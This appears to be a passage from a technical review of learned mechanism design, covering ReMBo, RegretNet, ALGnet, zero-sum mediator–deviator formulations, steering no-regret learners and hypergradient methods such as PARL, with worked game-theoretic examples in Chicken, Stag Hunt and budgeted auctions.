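With a single buyer, the penalty is unnecessary. The network holds a menu of up to 1,000 priced offers, and the buyer gets the one that is best for its type, so lying could not get it a better one. With several buyers, Ravindranath and colleagues went back to penalties. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned mechanisms, compares designs that build honesty in with designs that penalise gains. Building honesty in gives a guarantee within its assumptions but restricts the mechanisms the designer can choose from. Penalising gains is flexible, but its guarantee is only as good as the search for deviations.

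*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) is a forerunner for games with many steps. Its mediator plays on behalf of the agents who commit to it, and the others play for themselves. The only deviation to consider is refusing to commit. In the paper's public good game, each of three agents can contribute 1, and the group doubles the contributions and shares them equally. A mediator that only maximises its members' welfare contributes for them whenever it has at least two. With two members, each earns 1/3, while the third agent stays out and earns 4/3, which is more than the 1 it would earn by joining.

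The remedy is to contribute only 75% of the time when the third agent stays out. This lowers the outsider's expected reward to 1, so it no longer gains by staying out. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator with two learned penalty weights, one for members who would do better outside and one for outsiders who would do worse inside. A learned value network supplied both comparisons, so estimating the value of refusing took no separate training run. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten agents earned 0.005 with the simple mediator and 0.827 with the constrained one. With 25 agents, they earned 0.014 and 0.817.

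### ReMBo's objective

Guresti and colleagues address the remaining case, in which agents can replace their whole policy. In their method, ReMBo (recommender mechanisms for Bayesian stochastic games), the agents report their types once and then play the game without further contact with the designer. The mechanism is a neural network that takes the reported types and the current state of the game and outputs an action for every agent.

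The designer wants the highest expected welfare. Agent i can gain by departing from the plan in two ways. One is the combination of lying and disobeying that the incentive-compatibility constraint covers, and G_i^IC(θ) stands for the most it can gain that way when the true types are θ. The other is to refuse to take part, for which the gain is

$$G_i^{\text{IR}}(\theta)=\max_{\pi_i'}U_i\bigl(\pi_i',M^{\text{out}}_{-i}(\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\bigr)-U_i\bigl(M(\theta),\theta_i\bigr).$$

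M^out is a separate set of policies that the mechanism keeps for the other agents. If the expected gains are at most ε₁ and ε₂, then taking part, telling the truth and obeying form an ε-equilibrium, where ε is the larger of the two bounds.

The designer would have to pick ε₁ and ε₂ in advance, and could easily set them too low. In Chicken with private types, when both drivers are risk-averse, one must swerve and the other drive straight if neither is to gain by disobeying. The one who swerves can then gain by claiming to be a risk-taker, so no deterministic mechanism satisfies the constraint with ε₁ = 0.

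ReMBo therefore merges everything into a Lagrangian:

$$\max_M\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\Bigl[\sum_i U_i\bigl(M(\theta),\theta_i\bigr)-\lambda_1\sum_i G_i^{\text{IC}}(\theta)-\lambda_2\sum_i G_i^{\text{IR}}(\theta)\Bigr].$$

The penalty weights determine how much welfare the designer will give up to reduce deviation gains. For two risk-takers in Chicken, total welfare is 3 if one swerves and 2 if both dare. But the one who swerves earns 0 and would earn 1 by daring, so the extra unit of welfare comes with a deviation gain of 1. With any λ₁ above 1, the designer will therefore tell both to dare.

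RegretNet raises its weights on deviation gains during training, while ReMBo keeps them fixed, at between 20 and 100 in its experiments, against a weight of 1 on welfare. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies a sender whose messages must be worth obeying, gives some support for fixed weights, since weights chosen in advance worked better there than weights adjusted during training. But with fixed weights, the designer learns how large the remaining gains are only after training, and has to start again with other weights if the gains are too large.

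### Avoiding a training run at every update

ReMBo keeps a network Q_i for each agent and corrects it a little as the mechanism changes, to avoid solving every deviation subproblem from scratch. Q_i estimates what the agent will earn if it takes a given action now, while the others follow their recommendations, and then deviates as profitably as it can. A second network, V_i, estimates what the agent earns if everyone complies throughout.

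Training moves each network's estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$\text{for } Q_i:\quad r_i+\gamma\max_{a_i'}Q_i\bigl(s',a_i',M_{-i}(s'),\theta_i\bigr)\qquad\quad \text{for } V_i:\quad r_i+\gamma V_i\bigl(s',M(s'),\theta_i\bigr).$$

Here s′ is the next state. In the target for Q_i, the agent picks its own best next action while the others follow the mechanism. In the target for V_i, the agent follows it too. Because Q_i reflects the agent's best possible play from the next step onwards, even a deviation that benefits the agent only late in the game gives the recommended first action a Q-value above V_i. The designer therefore needs to compare Q_i and V_i only in the initial states.

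The incentive loss for agent i is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\sum_{\theta_i'}\sum_{a_i}\max\bigl(0,\;Q_i(s,a_i,M_{-i}(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)-V_i(s,M(\theta),\theta_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The designer's training loss can include the sum of all positive gains over complying, taken over each type the agent could report and each action it could take first.

In the earlier plan for a single round of Chicken with two risk-averse drivers, the row driver swerves while the column driver dares, so the row driver earns 1 by complying. After an honest report, swerving earns 1 and daring earns 0, so the row driver gains nothing by deviating. If the row driver claims to be a risk-taker, the column driver swerves, and the row driver earns 2 by swerving or 3 by daring. The loss adds these gains of 1 and 2 to get 3, although the best deviation gains only 2.

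The loss sums the gains from all profitable deviations, so it differs from the quantity in the Lagrangian. Most importantly, with accurate estimates it is zero exactly when no deviation is profitable. It also pushes against all profitable deviations at once. A loss that contained only the best deviation would not push against the second best until it became the best. But when gains remain, the sum can be misleading because an agent can use only one deviation. Ten deviations that each gain 0.3 add up to 3, so the loss penalizes them more than a single deviation that gains 2.

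Reducing the loss by gradient descent requires its gradient with respect to the mechanism's parameters. A better mechanism can lower Q_i by making the other agents harder to exploit, or raise V_i by making compliance more rewarding. But because actions are discrete, the gradient can be zero. For example, if the network gives daring a probability of 0.7 and recommends it, it still recommends daring after a tiny change in the parameters, so the loss doesn't change.

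The straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator avoids this problem. It represents swerving as the vector (1, 0) and daring as (0, 1). It adds random noise to the network's scores for the actions, picks the action with the highest noisy score, and passes that action's vector to Q_i and V_i. When it computes the gradient, it treats that vector as if it were the softmax of the noisy scores, say (0.3, 0.7), which changes smoothly with the scores. With a temperature of 1, which Guresti and colleagues use, raising the score for daring by 0.1 raises its softmax probability by about 0.02. The gradient is only approximate because it uses a mixture of the two actions in place of the one that was played.

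Finally, ReMBo saves data by using one replay buffer for the welfare objective, the deviations and the refusals to take part. The buffer stores past steps, each with its state, the actions of all agents, their rewards and the next state. It can be shared because Q-learning can learn from steps that some other policy produced. In the pseudocode, the buffer holds only the mechanism's own play, with some random actions mixed in for exploration. Agents never play out their best deviations in the simulator, so ReMBo's data on disobedience comes from these random actions, whose probability starts at 0.8 or more and falls to 0 in the matrix games and to 0.15 in the others.

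### Punishing an agent who stays out

The loss for participation has the same form, except that the agent makes no report and the others follow M^out. The network for M^out has its own parameters, and its policies are used only when an agent refuses to take part, so making them harsher doesn't affect play when everyone participates. Training can therefore reduce the loss by choosing policies for the remaining agents that leave the absent agent badly off. Guresti and colleagues compare this with the punishment strategies that sustain cooperation in repeated games.

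How harsh the punishments become depends on the training loss. The Lagrangian above rewards further harm to the absentee even when refusing already brings no gain. The actual loss counts only positive gains, so it stops encouraging harsher punishment once no first action is better than complying. The pseudocode also trains M^out on the remaining agents' welfare, which moves it back towards policies they would like to follow.

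Ravindranath and colleagues use the same kind of threat in their market for information. Two buyers compete, and each thinks that one of two states has probability 0.7. A buyer with value v gains v by guessing the state correctly and loses αv whenever its rival does. If one buyer refuses to take part, the seller reveals the state to the other. With α = 0.5, the buyer who refused then expects 0.2v, compared with 0.35v if the rival also had to guess, so the threat lets the seller charge up to 0.15v more.

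ReMBo's weak point is that nothing in its constraints makes it worthwhile for the other agents to punish one that leaves, so the threat need not be credible. The plan is an approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium but in general not a subgame perfect one, which would require the agents to want to follow it even after someone has left. Guresti and colleagues reply that the policies would be computer code, which agents can't easily rewrite and retrain in real time.

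This reply works for an agent who discovers during play that punishing someone lowers its own reward. It is less convincing just before play starts, when the mechanism has already handed out the punishing policies. The incentive-compatibility constraint assumes that an agent can swap its recommended policy for a better one at exactly this point. If agents can do that to cheat, they can also do it to avoid a punishment that would lower their own reward. The measured incentive to take part is therefore reliable only where punishing barely lowers the punishers' reward, or where something outside the game forces them to punish.

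### What the experiments found

Guresti and colleagues added their losses to three existing algorithms that maximise total reward, and compared each modified algorithm with the original. MA-TD3 trains a policy network using value networks that take every agent's action as input. VDN represents the team's value as the sum of one Q-function per agent, and DQN-T gives every agent the team's reward. All results are medians over five random seeds.

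The first of three groups of games contained Chicken and Stag Hunt, played repeatedly by two agents. In Stag Hunt, catching a stag takes two hunters and catching a rabbit takes one, and an agent's type is the animal it prefers. The second group was the motorway game with 15 or 30 drivers, where the second lane takes three times as long as the first with the same traffic. Each driver has one of two destinations and two chances to change lanes. The third group was two road networks with ten drivers, in which some roads slow down as more drivers use them and others always take the same time.

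| Game | Welfare, compared with the original algorithm | Deviation gains, compared with the original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Chicken and Stag Hunt | Usually somewhat lower | Lower; in Chicken, the original algorithms' gains from lying and disobeying are several times larger |
| Lane changing, 15 and 30 drivers | Higher in most cases, except with VDN | Lower, though plain VDN slowly becomes competitive |
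| Road networks, 10 drivers | Mixed, sometimes higher | Considerably lower in every case |

The lower welfare in the matrix games is expected, because incentives and welfare conflict there. In Stag Hunt, when a hunter who prefers stags meets one who prefers rabbits, hunting the stag together gives a total payoff of 5. But the hunter who prefers rabbits gets 2 of that and could get 3 by hunting a rabbit, so the stable outcome is that both hunt rabbits, for a total of 4.

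On the motorway the conflict is milder. Suppose ten drivers enter an empty road and their destinations don't matter. If eight take the fast lane and two the slow one, the total delay is at its minimum of 7.6 and nobody gains by switching, so a penalty on deviation gains doesn't reduce welfare. The conflict returns when one road has a constant travel time. Suppose the travel time on the first road equals the fraction of drivers using it, and on the second it is always 1. The total delay for ten drivers is lowest, at 7.5, when five use each road, but then anyone on the second road could save 0.4 by switching. Nobody gains by switching only when at least nine drivers use the first road, which raises the total delay to at least 9.1.

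In some cases, ReMBo achieved higher welfare than the original algorithms. Those algorithms maximise only welfare, and adding a penalty can't raise the best possible welfare, so they must have fallen short of their own optimum in these cases. The extra welfare is evidence about how hard these games are to learn, and it doesn't show that good incentives can be achieved without giving up welfare.

Guresti and colleagues conjecture that ReMBo explores better. They suggest that its shared replay buffer gradually fills with situations that arise while the algorithm learns about deviations and that would be rare in ordinary training. They say this needs further investigation, and their pseudocode stores no play by a deviating agent, which is a reason to doubt it. The incentive losses could still improve exploration indirectly, by steering the mechanism towards recommendations it would not otherwise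 have tried. Training the original algorithms on ReMBo's buffer would help to tell these explanations apart.

### How far the incentive results can be trusted

ReMBo's test is too strict because it takes the maximum over lies inside the average over types. Suppose an agent has two possible lies. The first gains 4 if the other agent has type A and loses 5 if it has type B. The second does the reverse, and both types are equally likely. An agent that must choose before knowing the other's type expects to lose 0.5 with either lie, so it will be honest. But the test picks the better lie for each type and computes a gain of 4, so the designer may give up welfare to prevent lies that the agent wouldn't tell.

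The maximum over policies, on the other hand, belongs inside the average. ReMBo's recommendations are public, so an agent can see what the others will do before deciding how to disobey. Ravindranath and colleagues train with both kinds of regret. In their interim regret, the buyer chooses the lie that is best on average over the other buyers' types, then chooses its disobedient action after seeing the recommendation. This matches what a buyer can do in practice, but each candidate lie must be averaged over many samples of the other buyers' types. ReMBo's stricter version needs only one list of types at a time, and it also protects the designer if agents learn each other's types.

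The restriction to deterministic recommendations reduces welfare in some games. In Garrido-Merchán's version of Chicken, the best stable deterministic recommendation gives a total of 9, against 10.5 for a mediator who randomises. Guresti and colleagues defend the restriction partly because deterministic advice needs no random-number generator. They also cite a theorem that in games with many players, deterministic strategies can approximate any Bayesian equilibrium. But that theorem concerns players who randomise independently, so it doesn't cover the mediator's advantage in Chicken, which comes from correlating the two drivers' actions.

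The most serious doubt concerns the measurements in the larger games. Guresti and colleagues computed the deviation gains exactly for Chicken and Stag Hunt, by trying every possibility. For the motorway and the road networks, they estimated the gains with the final value networks, which the mechanism had trained against. If Q_i underrates some deviation, nothing in training pushes the mechanism to remove it, and the evaluation will probably miss it as well. The advantage over the original algorithms may well be real, but a small estimated gain is weak evidence that an agent trained from scratch against the finished mechanism would find no profitable deviation.

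Q_i may also miscalculate the gain from lying. In the target as Guresti and colleagues write it, the others' next actions come from the mechanism under the true types, so a lie changes what the others do only in the first step. In ten rounds of Chicken without discounting, a risk-averse driver who falsely claims to be a risk-taker can gain 2 per round against another risk-averse driver, or 20 in total, but the formula would give a gain of 2. If the code follows the formula, ReMBo would still detect this lie but underestimate the gain, and it could miss a lie that benefits the agent only later in the game.

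ReMBo has no bound on how errors in Q_i affect the finished mechanism. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) gives such a bound for a different kind of mediator, which starts without knowing the deviation gains and estimates them during play. The bound limits how far the mediator's recommendations can be from optimal and from equilibrium, and it grows with the error in the estimated gains.

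## Can all the agents be replaced by one opponent who looks for deviations?

RegretNet runs a new search for each bidder's best misreport, and ReMBo keeps a separate value network for every agent. A single opponent could replace these separate searches and networks. The designer proposes a mechanism, the opponent picks an agent and a deviation for it, and the two train against each other. For many problems in the deviation form, this gives a two-player zero-sum game, and good algorithms exist for such games, even very large ones.

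### ALGnet's auctioneer and misreporter

In *Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020), Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg replaced RegretNet's search with a second neural network, the misreporter, which takes a list of values and outputs a lie for each bidder. Similar lists should have similar best lies, so what the misreporter learns from one list helps with others like it. The system, ALGnet, updates the misreporter several times for each update of the auction.

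ALGnet also does without RegretNet's rising penalty weights, which somebody has to tune for each setting. When Rahme and colleagues took the schedule for one bidder and two items and applied it to five bidders and ten items, RegretNet's revenue fell from 6.75 to 4.77. ALGnet minimises a loss with no weights in it:

$$-\bigl(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{R}\bigr)+R .$$

P is the expected revenue and R is the bidders' total deviation gain. The part in brackets comes from a theorem that any auction with one bidder can be converted into one where lying gains the bidder nothing and the revenue is (√P − √R)². By this measure, revenue of 1.00 with a gain of 0.01 is worth 0.81, while revenue of 1.01 with a gain of 0.02 is worth about 0.75. Rahme and colleagues use the same formula for several bidders, without a proof that it holds there. The final R only speeds up training.

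ALGnet did about as well as RegretNet. With five bidders and ten items, its revenue was 6.781, compared with RegretNet's 6.778. Its misreporter network also took less computation than the search it replaced.

The two networks work against each other, because a better lie raises R and therefore the auctioneer's loss. But each network has its own loss, and Rahme and colleagues note that the game isn't zero-sum. The auctioneer's loss also contains square roots and depends on the auction through a neural network, so the theory of zero-sum games doesn't guarantee that training will end at a good auction.

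### Fixing the honest reply

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) found an exactly zero-sum formulation in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*. They call the designer a mediator and the opponent a deviator. An extensive-form game is written as a tree, with a branch for every move and every random event.

The approach starts from the revelation principle, which lets the designer decide in advance that the agents will report truthfully and follow advice. Garrido-Merchán remarks that the rules alone must then produce this behavior, much as a reward function must when an engineer writes one for a single learner.

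With the agents' behaviour fixed, the only unknown is the designer's strategy μ, which lists the probability of each sequence of moves the designer could make. The designer's expected payoff is a sum over the endings of the game, each weighted by the probability of reaching it, so it is linear in μ. If agent i deviates to a strategy x_i while the others comply, the probability of an ending is the designer's part times agent i's part times the part due to chance. The deviation gain is therefore bilinear, meaning that it is linear in μ for a fixed x_i and linear in x_i for a fixed μ:

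$$\max_{\mu}\; c^{\top}\mu\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{x_i}\;\mu^{\top}A_i\,x_i\le 0\ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

The vector c holds the designer's payoffs and the matrix A_i holds agent i's gains from deviating. If the other agents were also free to choose, the formula would contain products of three or more unknowns and the argument would fail. In games where the revelation principle doesn't hold, the method still finds the best mechanism among those with honest and obedient agents, but another mechanism might be better.

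### The direct version

Moving the constraints into the objective with one penalty weight λ gives the direct Lagrangian:

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\; c^{\top}\mu-\lambda\sum_i \mu^{\top}A_i\,x_i .$$

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a game between two programs, a designer and a deviator. With probability one half, the deviator plays for one of the n agents, chosen uniformly at random, and otherwise nobody deviates. Only the deviator learns the result of this draw. All other agents comply. If agent i deviated, the designer scores −2λn times agent i's payoff. If nobody deviated, it scores twice its own payoff plus 2λ times the sum of the agents' payoffs. The designer's expected score is exactly the expression above.

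Garrido-Merchán's version of Chicken shows why this finds the best equilibrium. Each driver gets 6 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, they crash and get nothing. Suppose λ is 1 and the opponent disobeys three times out of four when the designer tells its driver to swerve.

- If the designer tells both drivers to swerve, welfare is 12. Each driver gains 1 by daring, so the opponent's expected gain is 0.75 per driver and the designer's score is 12 − 1.5 = 10.5.
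- If it tells one driver to swerve and the other to dare, welfare is 9. The driver who should swerve loses 2 by disobeying, so the expected gain is −1.5 and the score is again 10.5.

Telling both agents to dare scores 0, so no plan can score more than 10.5 against this opponent. The mediator's randomised scheme from the first section has a welfare of 10.5, which the designer can guarantee, so the scheme is optimal.

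The penalty weight has to be large enough for the opponent to do this. With λ = 0.5, telling both drivers to swerve is worth 12 − 1 = 11 even if the opponent always disobeys, so the designer would choose a plan that the drivers won't follow. In this game the weight must be at least 0.75. Zhang and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has a finite critical weight, above which the Lagrangian has the same solutions as the original problem. But the critical weight can be very large, and halving the agents' payoffs without changing the designer's doubles it.

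### Why a tax doesn't fit

The reduction requires the agents' reply to be known before the designer chooses anything. In the subsidy example from the first section, fixing the reply at action B would give the designer a payoff of 3 − x, which is linear in the subsidy x but wrong whenever x is below 1, because the agent then picks A. Zhang and colleagues say this requirement distinguishes their problem from Stackelberg problems in general.

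A designer could put the subsidy problem in this form by sending the agent an instruction along with the subsidy, so that the known reply is to obey. The designer's strategy would then be a probability for each pair of subsidy and instruction, or 20 numbers for ten possible subsidies and two actions. But a government setting taxes this way would need a probability for every combination of a tax schedule and a plan of work and spending for each household, and governments don't usually send households such plans.

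### How fast it converges, and for which equilibria

Both sides of the zero-sum game can use no-regret learners, which are algorithms whose average payoff over T rounds approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The designer then uses the average of its strategies over all the rounds.

A larger λ penalizes the designer more for deviations, but it also makes the payoffs larger and the learning slower. The remaining deviation gain is of order 1/λ, and the designer's payoff falls short of the optimum by order λ/√T. Setting λ to T^(1/4) makes both errors shrink like T^(−1/4). With optimism, where each learner uses the last round as a forecast of the next, the shortfall drops to order λ/T, and setting λ to √T gives errors of order T^(−1/2). If the constants are ignored, bringing both errors down to 0.01 takes 100 million rounds at the slower rate and 10,000 at the faster one. Zhang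 and colleagues also show that the designer can use its final strategy instead of the average, with errors of order T^(−1/4). This would help a designer whose strategy is a neural network, since averaging many networks is awkward.

The amount of computation in a round depends on the kind of equilibrium. In a communication equilibrium, agents report what they have seen and the designer advises them. A certification equilibrium is similar, but agents can prove some of what they report. In both, the designer may remember everything and can find the optimum in time polynomial in the size of the game tree (for certification, under a technical condition).

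In correlated equilibria, the designer gives advice without passing information from one agent to another, so it has to advise each agent as if it had forgotten what it knows about the others. This forgetting makes the problem NP-hard for all three correlated concepts that Zhang and colleagues consider. In the strictest, the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, an agent sees each piece of advice before deciding whether to obey it. In the two "coarse" versions, an agent has to choose whether to obey before seeing the advice, either at each decision point or once before the game starts. The algorithms still run for all three, but the computation per round can be exponential in the size of the game.

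Even a polynomial in the size of the game tree can be large, because the tree itself can be large. Ten rounds of Chicken have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible endings.

### Solving for a target instead

The threshold version avoids the large weight. The designer sets a target τ for its own payoff, and the opponent chooses how to attack. It can complain that the payoff is below τ, or it can deviate on behalf of an agent:

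$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{w,\,x}\; w_0\,(c^{\top}\mu-\tau)-\sum_i w_i\,\mu^{\top}A_i\,x_i .$$

The weights w_0, …, w_n are the probabilities of the opponent's attacks, so they add up to 1 and none can exceed 1. If all payoffs in the original game lie between 0 and 1, the payoffs in the game against the opponent lie between −2 and 2.

The value of the game is 0 if some equilibrium reaches the target and negative otherwise. Suppose the target in Chicken is 11. With probability 0.6 the designer tells both drivers to swerve, and otherwise the designer picks one at random to dare. Welfare is then 10.8, which is 0.2 short, and each driver gains 0.2 by disobeying an instruction to swerve. Recommending joint swerving more often reduces the shortfall but raises the drivers' gain, and recommending it less often does the reverse. So the opponent can always win at least 0.2, and no equilibrium gives 11. For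 a target of 10, recommending joint swerving with probability 0.4 is enough, since welfare is 10.2 and neither driver gains by disobeying.

The designer can therefore find the best target by binary search, which halves the range of possible targets with each game it solves. Seven games narrow a range of 1 to less than 0.01. The direct version needs only one game, but the designer has to solve that game more precisely. If the critical weight is 25 and the designer wants an accuracy of 0.01, it must solve the direct game to within about 0.0004, but each threshold game only to within about 0.01.

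### Tests on benchmark games

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with linear programming on 23 benchmark games and seven equilibrium concepts. The games included poker variants, Battleship and a game in which a smuggler bribes a sheriff. Each run had a limit of one hour. These are some of the runtimes for the direct version, where "accuracy" is the permitted error as a share of the game's range of payoffs:

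| Game (size of its tree) | Equilibrium | Accuracy | Linear program | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 3 players (12,688 nodes) | Extensive-form correlated | 1% | 21 min 25 s | 7 s |
| Battleship (1,420,639 nodes) | Extensive-form correlated | 1% | over an hour | 10 min 48 s |
| Battleship (254,239 nodes) | Certification | 1% | 37 s | 40 s |
| Sheriff (4,269 nodes) | Communication | 1% | 1 min 33 s | 1 min |
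| Sheriff (4,269 nodes) | Communication | 0.1% | 1 min 51 s | 10 min 8 s |

Learning was usually faster than the linear program, often by more than a factor of ten, and it solved several games on which the linear program ran out of time. The comparison somewhat favors learning, because its times are the best over several settings. Zhang and colleagues say that the results don't change qualitatively at the finer accuracy. This is true of most games, but for communication equilibria the linear program became the faster method in several games, as in the last row.

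A subtler problem is that approximate solutions can overstate the designer's payoff. Suppose an agent gains 0.001 by refusing an action worth 100 to the designer. An approximate equilibrium can include the action because it allows small gains from deviating, while an exact one may have to exclude it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the designer's payoff in an approximate equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from the exact optimum, and they list optimal values only for games that the linear program solved.

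On the smaller of these games, the threshold version did about as well as the direct one. On the larger games, especially those with three players, the direct version tended to be two to four times faster.

### Auctions over several rounds

They also designed auctions for bidders with budgets. In the smaller one, two bidders, each with a budget of 1, compete for one item in each of two rounds. Each bidder's value for each item is a random multiple of ¼ between 0 and 1. A bidder who wins early has less to spend later, so the usual argument for bidding honestly in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues measured positive deviation gains for second-price auctions in this setting.

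For this problem they used the direct version with λ = 25 and a descendant of the algorithms behind strong poker programs. After 10,000 rounds, the gap between what the designer could guarantee and what the opponent could limit it to was about 0.0004. The resulting auction earned more than every second-price auction they tried, even though they calculated the revenue of those auctions as if the bidders were honest. About 8% of the time, it gives an item away for free, which can encourage bidders to spend their budgets earlier. Economists designing such auctions by hand had come up with the same method.

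The larger auction has four rounds and values between 0 and 0.5 in steps of 0.1, and its tree is too big for methods that store every branch. Zhang and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning with policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO keeps a short list of strategies for each side and solves the small game between the lists, which gives each side a mixture of its strategies. It then trains a new best response to the other side's mixture and adds it to the list. Revenue was about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1.

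The method came close to the exact answer on the two-round auction, which is some reason to trust it. For four rounds there is no exact answer to compare with, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that best responses from deep reinforcement learning are inexact. This error probably makes the revenue of 1.1 too high, because if the trained opponent misses a profitable lie, the designer can keep an auction that real bidders would exploit.

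PSRO worked only with the threshold version. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on the direct Lagrangian and got much worse results, which they attributed to the range of rewards. In Chicken with λ = 25, for example, the designer scores 624 when both drivers swerve and nobody deviates, and −700 when a deviator dares against a driver who swerves. Raising welfare from 10.4 to 10.5 changes the average score by only 0.1. An algorithm that stores the whole game in a table can average out such large swings in score exactly, but a neural network that learns from sampled games has an error that grows with the size of the scores, so it misses the 0.1 difference.

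Guresti and colleagues also use large weights in ReMBo but don't have this problem, perhaps because their value networks predict the agents' ordinary rewards and they apply the weight only afterwards, in the designer's loss.

### Persuasion between language models

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of game, in which a designer sends messages, to conversations between language models. In one example, a professor writes recommendation letters to a company. One student in three is strong. The company gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. If the professor recommends every strong student and half of the weak ones, the company is just willing to hire everyone with a recommendation, and two thirds of the students get jobs.

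A strategy here is a prompt, and PSRO adds new prompts that a language model proposes as best responses. The method reproduced known solutions like this one and could also handle free-form letters. But its two players are the sender and the receiver, so the receiver isn't fixed to obey and neither player is a deviator. Instead, Li and colleagues penalize advice that the receiver would do better to ignore, and they estimate the penalty from one alternative action at a time. The search for better replies covers only prompts, so an equilibrium means that the search found no better prompt.

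### Paying agents to reach the equilibrium

A mechanism without profitable deviations may still fail if the agents are learning and have settled into another equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, two hunters who both chase rabbits have no reason to change individually, even if hunting the stag together would give them both more. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023), a companion to the paper by Zhang and colleagues, studies a designer who can pay the agents while they learn. The average payment per round must shrink to zero, but the total has to keep growing because the problem can't be solved with a bounded total.

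That designer knows the game, including what the agents want. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) removes this assumption. The designer then can't tell which equilibrium to aim for, so it maximises its average reward minus payments. It can't guarantee more than the best correlated equilibrium with payments, because the paper proves that against some no-regret learners, no designer can do better in the long run.

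*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (November 2026) extends this to games with several moves, where the designer sees only what happened in each round. To find out how much an agent dislikes an action, the designer offers bonuses for taking it, starting with 0.25 and 0.75. If the agent mostly refuses at 0.25 and mostly accepts at 0.75, the dislike lies roughly between the two, and the designer repeats the test on the narrower range. The designer needs two bonuses because an agent whose dislike equals the bonus is indifferent, so its behaviour reveals little.

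The designer feeds these estimates into a Lagrangian to compute its best extensive-form correlated equilibrium, and pays the agents to move to that equilibrium. The agents' disobedience and the designer's shortfall shrink like T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Average payments shrink only like T^(−1/8), so after 100 million rounds they would still be around 0.1 if the constants were 1.

The method assumes that agents keep a separate memory for every situation the designer announces and learn in each one independently. It also needs to test every action at every decision, for every combination of the agents' complete plans that could lead to that decision. Two agents with ten yes-or-no decisions each have 2²⁰ combinations of plans, so the method could need up to 42 million tests, each with its own search. The experiments cover Stag Hunt and a tiny form of poker.

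## How can a designer differentiate through an agent's best response?

An agent's best response to a tax or subsidy depends on the rate, so the designer can't fix the response in advance. But the designer can improve the rate step by step by following the gradient of its own payoff. Entropy regularisation guarantees that this gradient exists. To calculate it, the designer must work out how the agent's best response changes with the rate.

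### The direct effect and the effect through the agent

The designer's payoff F depends on its choice x directly, and also indirectly through the agent's best response π*(x). The hypergradient adds the two effects:

$$\frac{dF}{dx}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}+\sum_{s,a}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}\,\frac{d\pi^*(a\mid s)}{dx}.$$

The first term holds the agent's behaviour fixed. The sum measures what the agent's change in behaviour is worth to the designer.

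In the subsidy example, action B costs the agent 1 and earns it a subsidy of x, and the designer then keeps 3 − x. Suppose x = 1 and the regularisation strength is τ = 0.5. Both actions then give the agent a net payoff of 0, so it chooses B with probability p = 0.5. The designer pays the subsidy half the time, so the direct effect of raising it is −0.5 per unit. Raising the subsidy also makes B more likely: p rises at a rate of p(1 − p)/τ = 0.5. Each extra unit of probability is worth 3 − x = 2 to the designer, so the effect through the agent is 0.5 × 2 = +1.0. The hypergradient is the sum of the two effects, +0.5, so the designer should raise the subsidy.

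A designer who ignored the agent's response would keep lowering the subsidy, because the direct effect of raising it is −p, which is negative at every subsidy. The subsidy would reach zero and the designer's payoff would fall to 0.36. Following the hypergradient would instead lead to a subsidy of about 1.40 and a payoff of 1.10.

The designer could also estimate the slope by trial. It could let the agent adapt to subsidies of 0.9 and 1.1, observe payoffs of 0.945 and 1.045, and conclude that the slope is about 0.5. Thoma and colleagues compare HPGD with a method of this kind. The trial method needs only the designer's payoff, but it requires two best responses per update, while HPGD requires one. Each pair of trials also measures the slope in only one direction, which is a drawback if the designer has hundreds of settings to choose.

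### Second derivatives, and learning from human preferences

The textbook way to differentiate a best response uses the implicit function theorem. Suppose the parameters θ determine the agent's policy, and V(θ, x) is its return. At a best response θ*, the gradient of V with respect to θ is zero. It must still be zero after a small change in x, once the agent has readjusted, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}=-\bigl(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\bigr)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta x}V .$$

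The matrix of second derivatives in brackets, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the agent's return falls when the agent moves away from its best response. In the subsidy example, θ is the log-odds of choosing B. The second derivative of the agent's objective is −0.125 and the mixed derivative is 0.25, so θ* rises by 2 for each unit of subsidy. Multiplying by p(1 − p) = 0.25 gives a slope of 0.5 for the probability of choosing B, as before.

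*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) applies this theorem to an agent that learns from human preferences. People watch pairs of trajectories, which are records of what the agent did, and say which one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the model's rewards. If the model gives two trajectories total rewards of R₀ and R₁, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability e^(R₀)/(e^(R₀) + e^(R₁)). For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. The designer's choice x is the reward model's parameters.

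The usual procedure trains the agent, collects comparisons, refits the reward model to them and starts again. The refitting treats the comparisons as fixed data. But the agent produced those trajectories because of the reward model, and another model would have led to other trajectories. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore maximise the average log-probability U that the model gives to people's actual choices, over pairs that the trained agent itself produces. The hypergradient is

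$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\nabla_x U+U\sum_{h}\nabla_x\log\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)\Bigr],$$

where the sum runs over every step of both trajectories. The usual procedure has only the first term. PARL calculates the second with the inverse Hessian.

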